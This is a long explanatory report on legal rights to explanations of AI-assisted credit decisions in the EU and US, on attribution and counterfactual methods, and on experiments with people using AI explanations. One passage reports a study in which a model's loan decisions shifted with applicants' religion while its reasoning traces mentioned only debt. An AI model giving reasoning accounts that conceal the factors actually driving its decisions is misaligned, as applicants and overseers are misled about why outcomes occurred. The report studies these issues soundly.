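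The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of an Annex III system. The right applies if a decision rests on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so she learns both the reasons for the decision and who or what made it. Because the decision need only rest on the system's output, the right can also cover a refusal that a loan officer genuinely reviewed.

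Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a consumer group, concludes that it does not apply when the GDPR right does, but argues that the CJEU's standard for the GDPR right should also apply to Article 86, since both laws concern a right to explanation and use similar wording. BEUC also proposes that future guidelines call for explanations full enough to expose breaches of the Act itself, such as a lack of human oversight. Article 86's phrase "the main elements of the decision taken" gives that proposal little support.

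Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 13 and 14, along with the rest of the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates and a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so a benefits office could be among the last to comply.

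It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It sits in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave that date, but it predates the Omnibus. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, however, and the rules for classifying systems were also postponed. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger difficulty. If a high-risk system was already in use before the date the postponed duties start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date. Any credit agent in use in December 2026 is such a system. An applicant could argue that legislators would have listed Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it, but the exemption is broad enough that she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

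The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand explanations more directly. The Omnibus put it in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order the operators of these systems to give access to them, explain them and retain data, and it can impose periodic fines to compel correct and complete answers during an inspection. A lender that builds an agent on another company's model falls under other authorities.

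### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In 1976, long before machine learning became common, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that fills in the details, the creditor must give the applicant either a written statement of specific reasons or notice that she can ask for one. If she receives only the notice, she has 60 days to ask, and the creditor then has 30 days to answer, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

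The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, set out the rules in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The statement must give the principal reasons, so a creditor can't simply tell the applicant that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, even when their connection to creditworthiness isn't obvious (the official example is the age of the applicant's car). If none of the reasons on the CFPB's sample form is the real one, the creditor can't just tick the closest one.

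So the law requires the creditor to state accurately which factors counted, but not to describe how or why a factor worked against the applicant. The official interpretations in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The 2022 circular applied these rules to complex models. A creditor may not use a model if its complexity prevents the creditor from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. A note in the circular added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a creditor that relies on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed creditors that use AI and choose reasons from the sample form's checklist. According to a copy posted by Compliance Alliance,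 the circular warns that broad or vague reasons do not comply, and that creditors must disclose the real factors even when they would surprise the consumer.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final and that the CFPB is still reviewing the documents. Lenders lost an official interpretation of the rules, and the note about validating post-hoc explanations no longer has official backing. Lenders must still give accurate, specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which an agency cannot repeal by withdrawing guidance. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

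The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a creditor to disclose that it relied on outside information, such as data an agent retrieved with a credit-bureau tool. If the creditor used a credit score, it must also give the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain only the score, so the creditor must still give its reasons for the refusal.

Colorado is about to regulate automated decisions beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law would have been the first comprehensive one in any US state, but the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the earlier law took effect. The new law drops the old duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed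 and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). That test is looser than the GDPR's because the duties can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*, the main duties of the organisation that uses the tool are to give notice beforehand, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, and offer correction and meaningful human review. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

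### The lending agent under these rules

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it calls for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person | Reasons, true to the procedure actually applied | In force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider, for the use of deployers and authorities | Records | Starts 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and its staff | Information and controls for human oversight | Starts 2 December 2027 for credit |
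| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person | Reasons, and the AI system's role | Unclear |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Specific reasons, true to the factors considered | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployer to consumer | Reasons and records | Due to start 1 January 2027 |

In the first version of the loan case, where a scoring model is used, feature attribution is an obvious way to pick the principal reasons for an American refusal notice. The lender ranks the inputs that raised the applicant's estimated risk and reports the top few. This is lawful only if the ranking is accurate, since a lender that names the wrong factor violates Regulation B however carefully it computed the ranking. An attribution also gives an EU applicant part of the explanation she is owed by showing which of her data counted. A counterfactual would usually show her more about how the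 data counted.

The agent's decision is harder to assess. An American lender could write that the applicant's obligations were excessive in relation to her income, which is one of the reasons on the sample form. The letter might well comply, because the agent really would have applied that factor, but she would still not know about the £300. A court could find the letter too vague if it gave weight to the purpose of correcting mistakes, which Congress included among the purposes of the notice in a Senate report quoted in the 2022 circular. However, the rule that a creditor need not explain how a factor worked against the applicant supports the view that the letter complies.

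EU data protection law and Regulation B both require the reasons actually applied, and a model's reasoning trace can leave these out. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, religion shifted a model's loan decisions while the traces were about debt. A lender that copied such a trace into an American notice could unknowingly send an inaccurate statement, and the influence of religion could itself breach ECOA, which bans religious discrimination. Because a trace is already in plain language, it could still help a lender draft the "main elements of the decision" for Article 86, or help the loan officer interpret the output as Article 14 intends.

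The execution log is the natural way to meet Article 12, and Colorado's record-keeping duty seems to require something similar. The log is also the best evidence of which personal data the agent used. Sending the applicant the whole log would not satisfy the GDPR, for the same reason that describing every step does not. The lender would have to extract the statements the agent read, the payments it counted and the total it compared with the cap. The GDPR also gives the applicant the right to get a copy of her personal data and have errors corrected, so she could ask for the payment list directly.

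Regulation B divides lending systems into statistically validated credit scoring systems and "judgmental" systems, which cover everything else. A language model that reads bank statements and applies a policy is probably judgmental. For judgmental systems, the official interpretations tie the reasons to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". If the loan officer only signs the letter, that person is hard to identify, because the officer may have reviewed nothing and the agent is not a person. The sensible reading is that the lender must report what its agent relied on, but the regulation was not written with agents in mind and does not settle the question.

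The agent may also treat the same application differently from one run to the next. Suppose the lender reruns the application twenty times and the agent counts the gift as debt in twelve of them. The procedure "actually applied" to the applicant is the one in the run that refused her, so a rerun cannot replace the original log. But a counterfactual built from that run alone might mislead her, because an identical application could have succeeded the next day. The CJEU's case concerned a credit profile, so the court had no reason to say whether a controller must disclose this variation.

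Regulation B also requires creditors to keep the recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application, generally for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. The bank statements clearly qualify. The reasoning trace may qualify too, since each part of it became input for what the agent did next, but a lender could argue that it was only a by-product. If the lender deletes the trace but keeps the tool calls, a regulator could still find the £1,150, but not the agent's only written account of why it treated the transfer as debt.

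## How post-hoc methods work and where proofs and tests find them wanting

A lender that must give the real reasons for a refusal needs a way to find them. For the scoring model in the first version of the loan case, the main candidates are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. To explain the refusal, the lender would take five steps:

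1. List the applicant's facts in a form that a person can understand, so that a program can keep or remove each one. For a loan, removing a fact could mean replacing it with a typical value.
2. Make a few thousand altered copies of her application, each with a random selection of facts removed.
3. Run the scoring model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Weight the copies, so that those closest to her real application count most.
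5. Pick a handful of facts and fit a formula that adds up one score per fact, matching the model's outputs as well as possible on the heavily weighted copies.

The scores in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to application x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

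LIME can expose serious faults that a program's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of the collection.

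If the model's output curves sharply even for inputs close to the case being explained, no formula that only adds up scores will be faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Somebody also has to decide how similar to the original case the copies must be. Suppose a higher income improves an applicant's result up to £3,000 a month and makes no difference beyond that. For an applicant on £3,200, LIME would give income a score of about zero if it used only very similar applications, and a clearly positive score if it also used less similar ones. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of importance even when the model has only one input.

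### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP uses this rule to divide the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output among the model's inputs.

Suppose a model estimates the probability of approval from income and debt. With neither input known, the estimate is the average for all applicants, 0.50. Knowing only the applicant's income brings it down to 0.40, knowing only her debt brings it down to 0.30, and knowing both brings it down to 0.10. How much of the total drop belongs to income depends on which input comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

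| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two scores add up to −0.40, which is the full distance from 0.50 to 0.10. With n inputs, the score for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, as in the table.

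Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or the third. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME returns Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in one particular way. This version, called Kernel SHAP, is a common way to estimate the scores.

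The proof shows that SHAP is the only way to divide the output while satisfying these three properties. But a fair division may not answer the applicant's question. Her income scored −0.15, so she might think that an ordinary income would have raised her chance by 0.15. But replacing her income with the average over other people's incomes, while keeping her debt the same, raises the estimate by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30.

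### What happens when inputs are correlated

The model cannot run with an empty field, so SHAP must average over possible debts to find the output when only income is known. It can use the debts of applicants with the same income or those of all applicants. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP the first way and offered the second as an easier approximation that assumes the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, the two versions can give very different scores.

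Suppose a model reads only debt repayments, refusing the half of applicants whose repayments are high and approving the rest. The applicants' files also record mortgage size, and large mortgages and high repayments always go together. Under the first version, learning that an applicant has a large mortgage lowers the expected approval from 0.5 to 0, just as learning that her repayments are high would. SHAP therefore gives each input a score of −0.25, although the model never reads the mortgage. Under the second version, the mortgage scores 0 and the repayments score −0.5.

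An American lender that used the first version could falsely tell a refused applicant that her mortgage counted against her. The second version avoids this, but it requires running the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a large mortgage and no repayments. A more complicated model might give meaningless outputs for them, because nobody like that was in its training data. The second version still seems safer for a refusal notice, because the notice has to name factors that the lender actually considered.

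Even a score that accurately describes the model can mislead people about the world. Suppose December bank statements include annual bonuses, and the model has learned to subtract some amount from December incomes. The month is unrelated to whether people repay their loans, but it gets a score because the model uses it. That is useful for an engineer to know, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that December applicants are riskier borrowers.

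### Finding a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and others argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. With Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions. In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000.

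To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the application, looking for the altered version x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the distance between the real and altered applications. The first term penalises outputs far from the target, and the second penalises changes to her circumstances. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from several random points can produce several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues think are often more useful than a single one.

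The advice depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam, earlier grades and race, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance and race held to its two real values, the search suggested earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4, though the students' real averages ran from 2.4 to 3.7. They then divided each change by how much that input typically varies and added up the results, a measure that favours changing only a few inputs. This time the search left the earlier grades unchanged and altered only the exam score and, for the two black students, race.

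Those last two counterfactuals show that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is easy to verify by running the model on the altered application. But it can be impractical to act on. An applicant might need a new job to earn £45,000, and the model might then lower her score because she had just changed employer. Wachter and colleagues ignored such connections between inputs, partly because they also wanted counterfactuals to help people find errors in their data, and errors need not follow those connections.

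Counterfactuals can also give similar people opposite advice. Suppose a lender's model approves loans up to £5,000 and from £15,000, and refuses those in between. An applicant who asked for £9,900 would learn that she should have asked for £4,900 less, and one who asked for £10,100 that she should have asked for £4,900 more. Both statements are true, and any method that always picks the nearest approval will sometimes reverse direction between similar applicants.

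### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have helped, and a regulator may want to know whether the model responds to postcodes. Both want to predict how the output would change if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether attribution scores allow such predictions. Their theorem has three assumptions:

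- The attribution method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average or baseline output.
- The method is linear, so if a model is a sum of separate parts, its scores are the sums of the scores for those parts.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave differently in different regions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank baseline to the real input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that anyone who uses only the scores from a complete and linear method to decide whether a model has some behaviour, such as favouring slightly higher incomes, can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. For a coin toss, the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present and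 the probability of ruling it out when it is absent add up to 1, and no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

A model that adds an income part to a debt part shows why. Completeness and linearity require income's score to equal the income part for this applicant minus its average over all applicants. If the income part is 0.30 at her £2,500 a month and averages 0.45, income's score is −0.15. In one such model, the income part rises steadily with income. In another, it dips just above £2,500 and then climbs steeply, so that its average is also 0.45. Income's score is −0.15 in both models, but a small pay rise would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

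A score of zero can also be misleading. If the income part for an applicant equals the average, income scores zero even though the model depends on it. So a zero for postcode doesn't prove to a regulator that postcodes don't matter.

The theorem does not cover every model or method. If the model is known to be a straight line, the scores reveal its slope, so a score of −0.15 for an income £1,000 below average means that each extra £100 adds 0.015 to the model's output. The gradient, the model's slope at exactly the applicant's position, is not a complete method, and it correctly predicts the effect of tiny changes. The most useful alternative is to run the model again with a changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once somebody has defined the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can outperform many methods that are more complex.

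This favours counterfactual search over SHAP for recourse. It matters less when a lender uses SHAP to choose the principal reasons for an American refusal notice, because the notice only has to name the factors that counted. SHAP does measure how far each input moved the output from the average, if the lender has dealt with correlated inputs sensibly.

### Explanations that survived a scrambled model

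Researchers had found failures by experiment years before this proof. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier. They reasoned that if a method describes what a network has learned, its highlights should change when the network loses that knowledge.

The first test replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The networks tested were Inception v3, which was trained to recognise objects in photographs and was randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The second test shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network did no better than chance on new pictures.

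Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their pictures changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. In the first test, their pictures stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its positive and negative scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible for several stages. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the calculation, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the original picture, so the bird's shape shows whatever the network has learned.

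An edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model, also produced strikingly similar pictures. A doctor who saw a neat outline around an organ might take it as evidence that the network had examined the organ. An explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to scans at random can't provide that evidence, however plausible it looks.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of the first test depend on the task. Ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed on specially built images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other. Failing a randomisation test on a task is still a good reason not to use a method for that task. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can respond to changes in the model and still describe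 the model badly.

### When methods disagree

A lender that runs several explanation methods on the same prediction may find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

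Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on four datasets: criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They compared which inputs the methods ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input counted for or against the prediction.

Agreement between the methods varied widely. On photographs, LIME's and Kernel SHAP's rankings of the same patches of each picture had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Two gradient-based methods' rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants, perhaps because there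 were 20 facts to rank.

In a separate online study, about 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of that network's predictions. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. When they saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP two-thirds of the time.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In a linear model, the gradient for income is the same for everyone, while SHAP multiplies it by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. For an applicant with an average income, the gradient can be large while the SHAP score is zero, and both are correct. The problem is that people were choosing between methods without first deciding what they wanted to know. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question would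 also correct this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more on them. This would help a lender who has conflicting explanations, but it could also remove a useful warning that some of them are unreliable. Two methods can agree and both be misleading, and agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness when the model has been trained to produce it.

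Krishna and colleagues compared different methods on one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, applied one method to many models trained on the same data with different random starting points. The ranking of inputs by importance was unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their main example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Across 20 training runs, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half.

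They proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. By "complete" they mean that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, which differs from Bilodeau and colleagues' use of the word. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, some good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, but a stable one has to stay the same, so a ranking can be both only if it ties the two inputs, and then it isn't complete.

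The imbalance within a single model can be large. Gradient boosting, a popular method for credit data, builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. When two inputs are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use captures most of the information they share and leaves little for the other. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised version, the favoured input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two, or about 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. They needed a correction factor to make this formula match real models.

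One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the scores and report ties. This suits a researcher who wants to know which factors are generally associated with default. It may not suit a refusal notice, which has to describe the model the lender actually used. If one model relies more on income and another on the debt ratio, two different notices can both be accurate. The applicant might still object that the main reason for her refusal was partly luck, but that luck came from how the model was trained, so a better explanation method would not remove it.

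These results all assume that the lender is trying to be accurate, but Krishna and colleagues cite work showing that people can deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model perfectly, it would be the model, and the lender could use it instead. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't know which group she is in.

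This argument works best against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler imitation. A counterfactual is a true statement about the model, and an exact Shapley value is a correct calculation, so "wrong" is too strong a word for them. Rudin's practical worry still applies, because both can mislead people by leaving things out.

She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful and well prepared, she wrote, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. Her general reason to expect such results was that if a dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at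 least one of them is likely to be simple. Caraker and colleagues derive the instability of rankings from the same fact, that many different models can fit the data almost equally well.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) gives the conventional view that interpretability usually reduces performance somewhat. In a comparison by Davis and colleagues on home-equity loans, one or two plain rules came within three to five percentage points of a neural network, but if that gap held, a lender deciding 100,000 applications would make 3,000 to 5,000 more errors with the rules. Rudin would answer that people who can read a model also notice its faults, and that fixing them may close the gap.

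She proposed that nobody should use an uninterpretable model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would make organisations report how well interpretable models do on the same task. For credit scoring, the milder rule looks like a clear improvement, because it would take little effort and would replace assumptions about the accuracy gap with measurements.

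Correlated inputs are a problem for interpretable models too. Islam and colleagues point out that a linear formula can't separate the individual influences of correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues found the most extreme imbalance in Lasso, a method that builds short, readable formulas by dropping unnecessary inputs. Retraining might therefore replace income with the debt ratio, though the applicant could still read the formula used to refuse her.

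### Validation as an alternative

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London rejected the demand that medical AI be explainable even when that makes it less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain, because they have evidence that these treatments work. London argued that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, plausible theories can mislead doctors, and preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could harm patients. He wanted each system to be used only for tasks on which its accuracy and reliability had been tested.

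His argument also answers a moral objection. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that an official who approves an opaque system's output without knowing the reasons for it gives up her own agency and becomes the system's instrument. They imagine a bank employee who can explain a decision only by saying that the AI recommended it. But a doctor who prescribes lithium on the strength of good trials is surely exercising judgement. An official who knew that a system had been tested on thousands of similar cases might be too, though she would lack a reason specific to the applicant.

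That lack matters more in credit than in medicine. A hospital that uses AI to detect tumours can often find out later whether a tumour was there, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully measure its errors. The applicant also has a legal right to the real reasons, and a high accuracy rate over thousands of cases wouldn't reveal a mistake in her own file. London's position is therefore more convincing for diagnosis, where outcomes can often be checked and doctor and patient want the same thing, than for credit, parole or benefits. Rudin's is more convincing in those areas if a good interpretable model exists.

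No model that a person can follow comes close to a large language model at reading bank statements, summarising medical notes or drafting letters. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply to such tasks, because it covers only cases where an interpretable alternative performs equally well. Her claim about accuracy was mainly about data that already come as meaningful inputs, such as income and missed payments, whereas the loan agent starts with raw text.

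A lender could still separate the two stages. The language model would extract a list of debts from the bank statements, and an interpretable rule, such as the existing 40% cap on repayments, would make the decision. The loan agent went wrong before applying the cap, when it read the £300 gift as a debt, and Zhu and colleagues argue that attribution methods are of limited use on agents. Separating the stages would put the £300 on a short list that the loan officer could compare with the statements before anyone refused the loan, though it wouldn't explain the agent's mistake.

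## Experiments with people who decide with AI explanations

An explanation of the agent's refusal should make a loan officer more likely to uphold the refusal if it is right and to overturn it if it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations have this effect on doctors, students and people recruited online. Explanations often make people agree with an AI system more, but they help people spot its mistakes much less reliably.

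### How researchers test explanations

In the usual experiment, some participants decide alone, some see an AI system's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the last two groups shows what the explanation adds. A good study also reports how accurate the AI system is by itself, because if the system is more accurate than every group, participants would have done better to accept all its recommendations.

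Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of success, although it is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose loan officers review 100 of the agent's decisions, of which 80 are right, so that approving everything unread would give 80 correct outcomes. Without explanations, the officers accept 66 of the right decisions and 8 of the wrong ones, so they agree with the agent 74 times and reach the correct outcome 78 times. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right decisions and 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises to 94, but they still reach the correct outcome 78 times, and they accept more than twice as many wrong decisions.

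Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, which they can do only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that used only correct advice, to keep the study short. Because agreeing with the AI always meant being right, the experiment could not detect overreliance, as the paper acknowledges.

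Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a related flaw in earlier work. Explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have appeared to help. They ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. The AI's recommendations improved decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

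### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

In a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested AI explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the participants reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of these diagnoses that were correct.

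Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with an AI model's ratings. Three of the six ratings came from a standard model trained to be reasonably accurate, and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the ratings with explanations and 231 to see the ratings alone. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-ray to show which areas the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

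| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance. The interval also includes recoveries of more than half the loss, so the study does not prove heatmaps useless. But the researchers had made the fault unusually easy to see, so a dependable safeguard should have had a clear effect.

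Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. A bright patch over a bone shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician still has to infer that the model was estimating the patient's age and treating it as a sign of pneumonia. Many of the clinicians also had little reason to suspect this, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Warning them might have made the heatmaps more useful, though the study did not test this. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote that they expected the time pressure of real hospital work to make such errors worse.

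Another test of clinicians found a similarly small benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with highlighting that showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons all went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for part of these gains.

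The review also describes a trial in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that does not help them catch errors.

### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments provided 370 comparisons, each expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by how much performance typically varies between individuals. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5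 medium.

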